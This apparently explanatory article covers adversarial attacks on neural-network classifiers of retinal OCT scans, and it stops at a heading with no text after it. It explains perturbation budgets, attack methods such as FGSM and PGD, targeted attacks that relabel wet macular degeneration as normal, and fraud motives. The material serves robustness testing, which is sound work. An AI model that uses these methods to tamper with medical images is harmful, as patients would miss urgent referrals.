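# Adversarial attacks on classifiers of optical coherence tomography scans, and why clean-image accuracy misses them

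## OCT classifiers, clean-image accuracy and adversarial perturbations

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to show a cross-section of the retina, the thin layer inside the eye that detects light. It came into clinical use in the 1990s and is now a standard way to detect and follow several diseases that destroy sight. An OCT classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a diagnostic label to such an image. Good classifiers label well over 90% of ordinary test images correctly. But someone who knows how the network works can change its diagnosis by altering an image's pixels too slightly for a doctor to notice. High accuracy on ordinary images does little to predict how often this will succeed.

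### What the scan shows and what the labels mean

Tabia, Sidibé and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning from OCT Images*, compare OCT to ultrasound, with light in place of sound. The instrument sends light into the eye and measures the delay and strength of the echoes. Light travels too fast for a clock to time it over such short distances, so the instrument combines the returning light with a reference beam and works out the delay from their interference. The resulting image shows the retinal layers in detail, on the scale of thousandths of a millimetre. One sweep gives a single slice, called a B-scan, and a full examination can stack hundreds of slices into a volume. Most classifiers work on single slices, and "OCT scan" here means one slice unless the text specifies a volume.

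An OCT scan is a greyscale image with a grainy texture called speckle, which arises when light waves scattered back from the tissue interfere with one another. Speckle makes fine structures harder to read. It also helps hide tampering, because a shift of one or two grey levels is hard to see against the grain.

Many benchmarks sort scans under four labels, and Liew and Agaian (2025) describe the conditions behind them in *Comprehensive Survey of OCT-Based Disorders Diagnosis*. Drusen are small deposits that build up under the retina with age and mark dry age-related macular degeneration, in which central vision fades gradually. Choroidal neovascularization (CNV), which doctors also call wet macular degeneration, is the growth of abnormal blood vessels beneath the retina. These vessels leak blood and fluid and can quickly damage the macula, the small central area responsible for sharp sight.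 In diabetic macular edema (DME), high blood sugar damages the retina's small vessels, and the fluid they leak makes the macula swell. The fourth label, normal, means the scan shows none of these. On a scan, drusen typically look like bumps along one of the deepest bright layers, while fluid shows as dark pockets that thicken or lift the tissue around them.

How much a misclassification matters depends on which two labels are confused. In 2018 Daniel Kermany and colleagues published a classifier that tied each label to a referral decision. According to Shaw's summary in *AI, Transfer Learning, and Retinal Disease*, CNV and DME meant an urgent referral, drusen a routine one, and a normal scan only observation. An attack that changes the label from CNV to "normal" therefore moves a patient from urgent referral to no referral.

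### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a grey-scale scan as a grid of whole numbers, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Programs usually divide these by 255, so one grey level becomes about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scan of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 50,176 numbers.

The network passes the numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the products. In a convolutional network, the early layers respond to simple features such as edges and the later ones to larger shapes. A transformer, the main alternative, relates all regions of the image to one another from the start. In both, the last layer produces one score for each label. A standard formula converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.95 for CNV, 0.03 for DME and 0.01 each for drusen and normal, and the program reports the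 label with the highest number.

Training sets the network's weights using the loss, a single number that measures error. The loss is small when the network gives the correct label a high score and large when it gives that label a low one. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's score. If the scan in the example shows CNV, the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the network had given CNV a score of only 0.02, the loss would have been about 3.9.

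The gradient contains one number for each weight, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of labelled scans, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A clean image is a scan that has had the usual preprocessing but no other deliberate change. After training, the classifier's weights are fixed and it is tested on clean images that were not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly. Shaw reports that Kermany's classifier reached 96.6% on 1,000 test scans, which leaves 34 errors. Because clean accuracy is an average over images from ordinary scanning, it does not measure how the classifier performs on images constructed to make it fail.

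To construct an adversarial sample, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed, uses the gradient to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The pattern of changes is an adversarial perturbation, and the clean image plus the perturbation is the adversarial sample. For a clean image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that the network labels x correctly but mislabels x + δ, while no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount epsilon, known as the L-infinity budget. A budget of two grey levels is an epsilon of about 0.008 on the 0 to 1 scale. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a panda photograph that the network labels correctly. After a perturbation that people cannot see, the network labels it a gibbon, with a very high score.

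Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose that changing a single pixel by one grey level moves the loss by 0.0001, up or down depending on the direction, and that these effects add. If all 50,176 pixels of a scan change in the harmful direction, the loss rises by about 5, which takes the score of the correct label from 0.95 to below 0.01. If the same pixels change by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the loss typically moves by about 0.02. This is why a network can handle ordinary noise well and still fail against a perturbation no larger than the noise. Real networks are not exactly additive, but over a range of one or two grey levels the approximation is often accurate enough for an attacker to use.

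### The datasets

According to Tabia and colleagues, the dataset that Kermany's group released in 2018 is still the de facto standard for OCT classification. Many papers call it the UCSD set, after the University of California San Diego. Kermany (2018), in *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, sorts the scans into four folders, one for each of the labels above, and puts no patient in both the training and test sets. All the scans come from one make of instrument, the Spectralis. *Recent Advanced Deep Learning Architectures for Retinal Fluid Segmentation* describes how students discarded scans with severe artefacts, four ophthalmologists independently graded the rest, and two senior retinal specialists verified the labels.

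Papers give different sizes for this set. The whole collection has 207,130 scans, but most authors mean the training set, which has 108,312 scans from 4,686 patients: 37,206 with CNV, 11,349 with DME, 8,617 with drusen and 51,140 normal. Nearly half of the training set is normal and only 8% shows drusen. The test set adds 1,000 scans from 633 other patients, 250 for each label. A smaller version on the data-sharing site Kaggle has one fewer scan in each disease class than the training set and only 26,315 normal scans, according to the counts in *Classification of optical coherence tomography images using a capsule network*.

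OCTMNIST is a smaller version of the same scans. For *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) cropped each scan to a central square and reduced it to 28 by 28 pixels, from originals measuring 384 to 1,536 pixels in one dimension and 277 to 512 in the other. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) records that versions at 64, 128 and 224 pixels now exist. The reduction lowers clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained several networks of the ResNet family, a widely used convolutional design from 2016, and obtained clean accuracies between 74.3% and 77.6%. They warn that such small images may no longer show the disease adequately and that the set is not for clinical use. An attacker can change 784 values in a scan of 28 by 28 pixels and 64 times as many in one of 224 by 224, so attacks with the same epsilon are not equivalent tests at the two sizes.

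OCT-C8 adds four diseases to the usual four labels: age-related macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's vessels from diabetes), macular hole (a small break in the macula) and central serous retinopathy (fluid trapped under the retina). Each of the eight classes has 3,000 scans. The public files carry no patient identifiers, as *A two-stage deep learning framework with progressive feature fusion and attention mechanisms* points out, so nobody can check whether scans of one patient appear in both the training and the test set. If they do, a network can gain accuracy by recognising eyes from its training set. *Deep Learning for Multi‐Disease OCT Classification in Clinical Retina Practice* uses OCT-C8 alongside the researchers' own 9,732 scans from an eye clinic in Ardakan, Iran, which carry the same four labels as Kermany's.

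| Dataset | Labels | Training scans | Validation scans | Test scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kermany, full labelled version | 4 | 108,312 | none | 1,000 |
| Kermany, Kaggle version | 4 | 83,484 | none | 1,000 |
| OCTMNIST | 4 | 97,477 | 10,832 | 1,000 |
| OCT-C8 | 8 | 18,400 | 2,800 | 2,800 |

*OCTID* (Gholami, Roy and colleagues, 2018) is far smaller, with a little over 500 scans of 512 by 1,024 pixels in five classes: normal, macular hole, age-related macular degeneration, central serous retinopathy and diabetic retinopathy. The scans came from a different instrument, the Cirrus, at a hospital in Chennai, so the set is useful for checking whether a result depends on the Spectralis. Only "normal" means the same thing in OCTID and Kermany's set, so a tester who wants to run one classifier on both has to merge or drop labels first.

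### Large pretrained retinal models

Much of the current work starts from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many retinal images, mostly without diagnostic labels, that needs only a little further training for a particular task. RETFound has one network for OCT scans and another for photographs of the retina; at least 85% of its OCT scans came from a single collection of diabetic patients at Moorfields. Morano, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, trained their model on 261,184 samples, each combining an OCT scan with a second type of retinal image and a map of the retinal layers. They hid parts of the input and trained the network to reconstruct them. To test it on diagnosis, they froze the network and trained only one added final layer. Over nine OCT tasks, MIRAGE averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) of 84.0%, against 81.5%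 for RETFound. OCTCube-M, which appeared in April 2026, works on whole OCT volumes and was trained on more than 26,000 of them, or 1.62 million slices. According to WashU, the St. Louis university where part of the team works, it is still a research system, and it identified six of eight retinal diseases more accurately than a model trained on single slices, by about four to six percentage points. All these results are on clean images. Morano and colleagues have also made MIRAGE public, which helps other researchers but also lets an attacker download nearly every weight of a classifier built on the frozen network.

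### An early test in ophthalmology

In 2020 Yoo and Choi tested whether adversarial attacks could mislead classifiers of ordinary fundus photographs, which show the retina from the front, ultra-widefield photographs, which show much more of its outer parts, and OCT scans. Each classifier was binary and detected either diabetic retinopathy or diabetic macular edema. Yoo and Choi used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount, epsilon, in a single step in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM is one of the simplest gradient attacks, and they did not adapt it to medical images.

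Zbrzezny and Grzybowski see the same pattern in the results as in earlier work by Ma and colleagues, whose attacks fooled networks trained on five sets of medical images more easily than networks trained on everyday photographs. Ma and colleagues offered two explanations. First, medical images are full of fine biological texture, which creates regions where the loss reacts strongly to small changes. Second, the networks are usually large designs made for photographs, and retraining them for a narrower medical task can make the loss very sensitive to the input. Both explanations are plausible for OCT, because the scans contain speckle and because researchers tend to take networks from general computer vision with few changes, a habit that Tabia and colleagues criticise.

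*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compares four ResNets of different depths on OCT scans, using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. Epsilon was 4, which makes sense only as grey levels out of 255, or about 0.016 on a 0 to 1 scale. The attack reduced the accuracy of the deepest network, with 50 layers, from 88.67% to 67.95%, and that of the shallowest, with 8 layers, from 78.12% to 47.28%. The 8-layer network ranked second on clean scans, seven points ahead of the 20-layer network, but last under attack, 15 points behind the 20-layer network.

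## Deciding what the attacker can change and know

Before running any attack, a tester has to choose a threat model, which sets out what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows about the classifier and what result the attacker wants. A robustness figure means little without a threat model, because the same classifier can keep most of its accuracy under one and lose all of it under another.

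### The budget for each pixel

The usual limit is an L-infinity budget. For a clean image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker may submit any image x′ that meets two conditions:

max over all pixels i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The attacker may change every pixel by the full budget at once, but pixel values must stay in the valid range, so a black pixel cannot become darker. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as a search through the allowed images for the one with the highest loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after this search. The search can fail to find an image that the classifier mislabels even when one exists.

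Networks first trained on colour photographs take three colour channels as input, so programs copy a grey-scale scan into all three. An attack that alters each copy separately produces a faintly coloured image, which a grey-scale file cannot store. The tester should therefore compute one change per pixel and use it in every channel, a further condition that general attack software may not apply.

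The main alternative, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 scan changes by 0.01 (2.6 grey levels), the L2 distance is 0.01 × √50,176, or 2.24. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 2.24 could also turn five black pixels white, at a distance of √5, just under 2.24. Those specks might well be visible, and an L-infinity budget of 0.01 rules them out. L2 distances also grow with image size. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 scan by 0.01 gives a distance of only 0.28.

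A patch attack confines the attacker to one region of the image but allows any change inside it. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested patches and small perturbations on classifiers for fundus photographs, chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin. On fundus photographs, PGD with full knowledge of the network reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0%, and a patch reduced it to 0.3%. As a control, they used patches made from the real images that the network assigned most confidently to the wrong class, and accuracy fell only to 78.5%. Covering part of the image therefore explains little of the drop. Anyone who looks at the image can see a patch, so this threat model suits systems whose input nobody checks.

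### Grey levels, rounding and saved files

To convert a budget from the 0 to 1 scale into grey levels, multiply it by 255.

| Epsilon on the 0 to 1 scale | Grey levels out of 255 | Largest whole-level change within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.0039 (1/255) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.0078 (2/255) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 0.0157 (4/255) | 4 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 5 |
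| 0.031 (8/255) | 8 | 8 |
| 0.063 (16/255) | 16 | 16 |

The last column matters because common image files store 8 bits per pixel, which allows only whole grey levels, while attack software computes with fractions. Suppose a pixel has grey level 120 and the attack adds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new value is about 120.26, which the file stores as 120. If the attack changes every pixel by that amount, the saved file is identical to the clean image. Rounding to the nearest level removes any change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196, and enlarges some of the others. A change of 0.01 becomes three full levels, or 0.0118, so a tester with a budget of 0.01 has to stop at two levels.

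In *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) attacked classifiers of Kermany's scans with budgets of 0.005 and 0.01 (1.3 and 2.6 grey levels). Both budgets are large enough that an attack can survive being saved as an 8-bit image. To train their defence, they used smaller changes, drawn at random between 0.001 and 0.003 (0.26 and 0.77 grey levels). Saving would erase nearly half of these. This is not a flaw in the training, because the samples are never saved to a file, but an attack of that size would often fail against a system that reads 8-bit images.

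Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), found that rounding to whole grey levels rarely mattered for FGSM at an epsilon of 0.1 (25.5 grey levels), but that they could not neglect it for their own, much smaller perturbations. They counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding, and they could repair attacks that rounding had spoiled by adjusting single pixels. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) compares success rates before and after rounding and concludes that the losses are far more serious than researchers had thought. An attacker can reduce these losses with the method in *DMS* (2024), which uses the gradient to decide whether to round each fractional value up or down, instead of rounding to the nearest level.

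Compression can also weaken a perturbation. According to *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), saving an image as a JPG often undid small FGSM perturbations but not larger ones. A format with finer steps preserves small changes better. With 12 bits per pixel there are 4,096 levels, so a change of 0.001 spans about four of them. It is safest to save each adversarial sample in the format that the clinic uses and reload it before counting errors.

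### A budget applied on the wrong scale

A second conversion error can weaken a test without changing the reported epsilon. Many OCT classifiers start from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and these networks need normalized inputs. For each colour channel, the program subtracts the ImageNet mean μ from the pixel value and divides the result by the standard deviation σ. For the red channel, μ is 0.485 and σ is 0.229.

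Qasaimeh, Ali and Abu Al-Haija (2026), in *GreenShield*, calculate the effect of adding the attack's perturbation after normalization. Because normalization divides by σ, a change of ε in the normalized value changes the pixel by only ε × σ. If σ is 0.229, a reported budget of 0.3 changes the pixel by at most about 0.069, or 17.5 grey levels, which is less than a quarter of the 76.5 grey levels that the reported budget implies.

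At the budgets common in OCT work, the same error can remove the attack entirely. A nominal budget of 8/255 (0.031, or 8 grey levels) shrinks to about 1.8 grey levels. A nominal 2/255 (0.0078, or 2 grey levels) shrinks to 0.46 of a level, which is lost when the image is saved as an 8-bit file. A classifier could then pass the test with its clean accuracy intact because the saved images were unchanged.

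The remedy is to make normalization the first layer of the model. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values between 0 and 1, and the model normalizes the altered image. Qasaimeh and colleagues say that earlier OCT studies rarely examined the problem. They did not measure how the two procedures compare, but their arithmetic is enough to show that the budgets differ.

Some networks use another scale, from −1 to 1, on which the same epsilon is half as large a change in the pixel as on the 0 to 1 scale. Finlayson and colleagues give an epsilon of 0.02 for their PGD attack without naming the scale. It could mean 5.1 grey levels on the 0 to 1 scale or 2.6 on the −1 to 1 scale, and a reader who wants to repeat the attack has to guess.

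### How visible the changes are in a speckled scan

The L-infinity budget is a rough proxy for whether a viewer would notice a change to an OCT scan. Speckle tends to be stronger where the image is brighter. *RetiWave-Mamba* (2026), which tests classifiers on OCT-C8 scans with artificial speckle, models it as noise whose variance depends on the grey value. In a bright retinal layer, neighbouring pixels can differ by tens of grey levels, which easily hides a change of 8 levels (0.031). The dark area above the retina is smoother, so the same change might show as a faint pattern, especially if the viewer raises the contrast, since a fourfold stretch turns 8 levels into 32.

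How visible a change is also depends on how it is arranged. If half the pixels in a region rise by 4 levels (0.0157) and half fall by the same amount, in no visible order, the result resembles grain. Raising a square block by 4 levels uses the same budget, but the block's straight edges may catch the eye.

Some harmless changes exceed a per-pixel budget of 8/255 (0.031, or 8 grey levels). Shifting a scan sideways by one pixel leaves the anatomy intact and looks the same to a doctor, but it changes many pixels in speckled areas by tens of levels. Brightening the whole scan by 10 levels (0.039) also exceeds the budget.

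Results from other kinds of eye image do not establish how much a doctor would notice in an OCT scan. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski criticise an attack that adds artificial speckle to fundus photographs, saying that people can see it at first glance, but fundus photographs, unlike OCT scans, have no natural speckle to hide it. A tester can check a chosen budget by showing ophthalmologists clean and altered OCT scans in random order, at the display settings they normally use.

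### What the attacker knows and wants

Dong and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its gradients. In a grey-box attack, the attacker needs the model only while training a second network, which then produces perturbations without it. A black-box attacker can only submit a limited number of images and read the scores. A "no-box" attacker cannot query the model at all, and has to build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target.

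Other researchers use "black-box" for both of the last two cases. Finlayson and colleagues used it for an attack they built on a separately trained network of the same design as the target, which Dong and colleagues list as no-box. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.01% on fundus photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin photographs, while an attack with full knowledge of the target reduced it to 0% on all three. A test report should therefore specify whether the attacker had the weights, the design or the training data, and how many queries the attacker could make.

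Dong and colleagues think the two settings in which the attacker has no access to the model are closer to clinical practice. White-box tests are still the natural starting point, because a defence that depends on secret weights fails once they leak, and models such as MIRAGE have public weights.

The attacker's goal also affects the count. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a chosen one, which is usually harder. Kermany's four labels allow twelve confusions. Two of them, CNV to DME and DME to CNV, may lead to the wrong treatment but still leave the patient with an urgent referral. An untargeted test counts these as full successes. Someone who wants to hide disease needs the label "normal", so a tester concerned with missed referrals should attack CNV and DME scans with that target and report the result separately.

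### Where someone could alter the file

A scan usually passes from the scanner to an image archive and then to a program that crops or resizes it for the network. An attacker who changes the archived copy has to fool both the classifier and any doctor who opens the file, and the perturbation has to survive the resizing. If the attacker changes only the cropped or resized copy on its way to the classifier, the doctor still sees the clean scan. The perturbation then need not be invisible, so a test with a budget of one or two grey levels (0.0039 or 0.0078) may understate the danger. Li and colleagues tested this second kind of attack, perturbing scans after cropping them to 224 by 224 pixels.

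Finlayson and colleagues propose that imaging devices store a hash of every image at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. The classifier's software could recompute the code and compare it with the stored one before accepting a scan. This would expose any later tampering, unless the attacker could also replace the stored code. They add that hospitals have no universal system for verifying that data arrive unchanged, and that hospital software is slow and expensive to update.

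A hash cannot detect interference that happens before the image is captured. In one of their examples, an ophthalmologist fixes an adversarial patch to the camera lens, so every photograph contains it. This is harder to imagine for OCT, because the instrument reconstructs each slice from the delay of returning light, and a pattern on the lens would not simply appear in the picture. The reconstruction software is a more plausible target. Dong and colleagues describe such attacks on ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, which also compute their pictures from raw signals.

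### Who would gain

Finlayson and colleagues describe mostly financial motives, which come from the American system of paying for care. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Doctors who earn a fee for each procedure have a reason to diagnose more disease. One dermatologist in Florida received 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm each diagnosis before paying, a dishonest doctor could perturb the images until it did.

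Insurers would want the opposite label. In the example from ophthalmology, an insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy, so it perturbs mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. A company testing a drug would also have a motive to perturb scans if regulators used a classifier's reading of them to judge whether the drug worked. Small perturbations could make the treatment look effective, and the images would still look genuine if the company later published them.

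A fraudster could submit another patient's scan instead of perturbing the real one. Finlayson and colleagues respond that retinal images are almost as individual as fingerprints, so software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and flag a substitute, while a perturbed image still shows the right eye. They also expect attackers to choose borderline cases, where specialists disagree and a wrong label arouses little suspicion. But if nobody checks identity, substitution takes less skill than perturbation and works against any classifier, however robust.

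### How realistic the threat is

All these scenarios were hypothetical in 2018, and searches up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of an adversarial perturbation used against a working diagnostic system. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an anonymous page, describes a six-week attack on chest X-rays at a hospital trust in England. It does not count as a documented case because it names neither the trust nor the software vendor, and the searches found no news report or regulator's notice to support it.

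In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), a University of Pittsburgh team used a generative network to alter mammograms so that they falsely suggested or hid cancer. The diagnostic model misread 69.1% of the altered images, according to Health Imaging's *Staged cyberattack altering mammography images deceives both AI and radiologists*, and five radiologists distinguished real from fake with accuracies between 29% and 71%. In a 2026 study described in The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, 17 radiologists reached 75% accuracy on the same kind of task once they knew that some images were artificial. These experiments show that people can miss manipulated images and that a forger has options outside any small L-infinity budget.

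Criminals who break into a hospital's network have simpler ways to make money than attacking a classifier. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable at a time of record attacks on healthcare, but the threat in its headline is extortion. Evidence on insurance fraud is thin and mixed. In RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes*, the insurer Highmark says it has begun to see fraud that uses AI, while the hospital group UPMC and Pennsylvania's Medicaid agency report no significant number of attempts.

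Scans can also degrade without an attacker. Patients move and instruments differ, so some scans come out blurred or faint. *RetiWave-Mamba* tests classifiers under added speckle, and *RetiDual-Select* (2026) tests them under blur and changes in contrast. A clinic with time for only one kind of test would have good reason to test for ordinary degradation. Robustness within a small perturbation budget does not guarantee robustness to ordinary degradation, which easily exceeds that budget. If the contrast of a scan falls by a fifth around mid-grey, a pixel at level 200 drops by about 14 levels (0.056), well beyond a budget of 8/255 (0.031, or 8 levels).

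Worst-case tests reveal which image features a network relies on. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained a network on medical images, then perturbed each training image it had labelled correctly by up to 4/255 (4 grey levels) until the network gave it a randomly chosen label. They stored the perturbed images under these false labels and trained a second network on them. To a specialist, these would look like ordinary images with wrong labels. Yet the second network scored above chance on untouched test images in all five datasets, reaching 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. It could only have learned to do this from faint patterns that carry real information about the diagnosis but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

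For OCT they compared an ordinary network with one adversarially trained at the same budget, using OCTMNIST scans at 32 by 32 pixels. On clean images the ordinary network had the higher balanced accuracy, 82.90% against 72.60%. Under artificial noise, blur, contrast changes and similar corruptions it averaged 27.72%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the adversarially trained network averaged 60.90%. So the ordinary network, which had failed under attack, also failed on corruptions that no attacker had designed. If more than about 24% of a clinic's scans were this badly corrupted and the rest were clean, the adversarially trained network would have the higher average.

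That figure is only a rough guide, because the images were tiny and the corruptions synthetic. Mouton and colleagues did not try training the ordinary network on corrupted scans, and doing so might have narrowed the gap without the ten-point loss on clean scans.

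## Measuring accuracy on clean and ordinarily degraded scans

An attack test compares accuracy on scans before and after an attack alters them. Clean accuracy should therefore hold for new patients, but the way researchers divide OCT datasets often makes it too high.

### Slices of one eye in both training and test sets

Neighbouring slices in an OCT volume are often only hundredths of a millimetre apart, so they show almost the same anatomy and much the same noise. If slices are split randomly between the training and test sets, many test slices will have a nearly identical slice in the training set, and the network can label them by recognising the eye. Keeping all of a patient's slices in the same set prevents this. Keeping each volume's slices together may not, because a patient can have several volumes of the same area.

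In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) measured the effect on three public datasets: OCT images of breast tissue from the AIIMS collection, the Srinivasan set of retinal scans, and two versions of Kermany's set. They trained LightOCT, a small network with two convolutional layers, from scratch. For each way of splitting the data, they trained 50 networks by running five-fold cross-validation (five networks, each trained on a different portion of the data) ten times.

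| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy, split by image | Accuracy, split by patient or volume | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIMS breast tissue | 2 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 4.3 |
| Srinivasan | 3 | 89.9% | 60.3% | 29.6 |
| Kermany, version 2 | 4 | 77.0% | 66.9% | 10.1 |
| Kermany, version 3 | 4 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 6.7 |

The Srinivasan set has 3,231 images from only 45 people, about 72 each, so a network has many chances to learn individual eyes. The breast images also come from 45 people, with even more images per person, yet the inflation was much smaller. Tampu and colleagues suggest that telling cancer from healthy tissue is an easier task, so having seen the patient before helps less. LightOCT is a weak classifier by current standards, and the inflation may differ for a large pretrained network.

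A more recent comparison found that splitting by image barely inflated accuracy. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two pretrained networks on OCTDL, a set of 2,064 scans from 820 patients with seven labels. When they split by image, 76% to 78% of the test scans shared a patient with a training scan. Accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points higher than with a patient-level split for one network and 0.5 points higher for the other, well within the variation between runs. OCTDL averages only 2.5 scans per patient, which may explain part of the contrast with the Srinivasan set. The comparison was not tightly controlled, since the two splits had different test scans and the software versions may have differed. Daga and Ramu still recommend splitting by patient, because patient overlap may inflate accuracy more in other datasets.

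### Which public splits are affected

Tampu and colleagues found that 92% of the test scans in the split supplied with version 2 of Kermany's dataset belong to patients who also appear in the training set. LightOCT scored 91.1% on that split and 70.4% on the one supplied with version 3, where they found no patient identifiers shared between the training and test sets. The Kaggle copy has the same number of training scans as version 2 (83,484), so it may have the same overlap and is worth checking.

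*RetiDual-Select* kept the 968 test scans of the older release and removed all other scans of the same patients. This left 54,253 scans for training and validation, about two thirds of the original number. A classifier built on RETFound still reached 98.14% on the test scans, so clean accuracy in the high nineties does not by itself indicate leakage.

Checking patient identifiers does not reveal every problem. In *TPA-ConvNeXt*, Sobahi, Atila and colleagues (2026) computed a hash of every file in their copy of Kermany's set and found that 45 of the 1,000 test scans were also in the training folder. Of these, 41 were labelled DME. Their accuracy stayed at 99.9% after they removed the duplicates, but it could hardly have changed, because the network had made only one error on the full test set.

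OCTMNIST looks safer. Yang and colleagues split Kermany's training scans into training and validation sets and used the separate 1,000 scans for testing. The total of 109,309 scans is close to the size of version 3. *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon* (2020), which introduced the MedMNIST collection, describes the splits made for that collection as patient-level.

OCT-C8 has no patient identifiers, but the *RetiDual-Select* audit found that 31.74% of its files were byte-for-byte identical to files in Kermany's set, which does have them. Using these matches, the researchers traced 724 of the 2,797 OCT-C8 test scans to patients who also appear in its training or validation data. The true number may be higher, since most of the dataset remains untraceable. Shared patients may therefore have inflated the 98.39% that Vijayan, Veerapu and Nisha (2026) report on the standard OCT-C8 split in *A spatial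 adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework*. Because the two datasets overlap, similar results on OCT-C8 and Kermany's set are also not independent confirmations.

*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) still splits Kermany's scans by image, though it warns that the result is not evidence of performance on new patients. A tester can avoid the problem by grouping scans by patient identifier before splitting and then comparing file hashes across the sets. Even with a clean split, the measured accuracy applies only to the instrument that made the scans. Tabia and colleagues point out that training and testing on Spectralis scans alone gives no evidence about other devices.

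None of these leakage comparisons included an attack, but overlap between the training and test sets would probably inflate robust accuracy too. A network trained on altered versions of one slice could learn to withstand the same alterations on a nearly identical slice in the test set, without becoming more robust on scans from a new patient.

### Sampling error in a test of 1,000 scans

Even with a sound split, a test set is only a sample. If a classifier labels a share p of n independent scans correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

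1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a classifier labels 92% of 1,000 test scans correctly, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, so its accuracy on the wider population could plausibly be between 90.3% and 93.7%. Testers sometimes run a slow attack on a small sample, and with 100 scans the margin at 92% grows to 5.3 points.

The formula treats every scan as independent, but the 1,000 test scans in Kermany's version 3 come from 633 patients. If the classifier got either all or none of each patient's scans right, there would be only about 633 independent results, and the margin would be about 2.1 points. A patient-level bootstrap accounts for this dependence. *Multi-class classification of central and non-central geographic atrophy using optical coherence tomography* used this method, drawing test patients at random with replacement, keeping all of each patient's visits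 together and recalculating the results 2,000 times. The spread of the recalculated values gives the margin.

A tester can measure the drop in accuracy under attack more precisely than either accuracy alone, because both accuracies come from the same scans. Suppose accuracy falls from 92% to 90% on 1,000 scans. The margins of error for the two accuracies overlap, but if 20 scans went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the margin for the drop is only about 0.9 percentage points. The tester needs each scan's result before and after the attack to calculate this margin. None of these margins covers the variation from retraining the network with a different random seed.

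### Sensitivity for each label

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a given condition that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier can have high overall accuracy but low sensitivity for one condition. For example, a classifier that makes 80 errors on a test set with 250 scans for each of Kermany's four labels has an accuracy of 92%. If 65 of those errors are on drusen scans, sensitivity for drusen is 74%, while the other three labels average 98%. The margin of error is also wider for the drusen figure than for overall accuracy, at about 5.4 points, because the drusen figure is based on only 250 scans.

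Drusen is particularly likely to be missed because it makes up only 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. A network trained on that mix requires stronger evidence to predict drusen than to predict a more common label. One correction is to multiply each score by the label's share in the test set divided by its share in the training set, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. The factor is about 3.1 for drusen and 0.53 for normal. If a network gives a scan 0.6 for normal, 0.2 for drusen and 0.1 for each of the other labels, the correction changes the prediction from normal to drusen.

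Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied how often networks keep their label when an image is slightly rotated, blurred, compressed or otherwise altered. On OCTMNIST, many of the unchanged labels were wrong, so a robustness test has to count correct labels. Correcting for the mix of labels closed about 40% of the gap between the rate of unchanged labels and accuracy. This correction suits a balanced test set, and a clinic where drusen is rare would need different correction factors.

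### Noise, blur, contrast and compression

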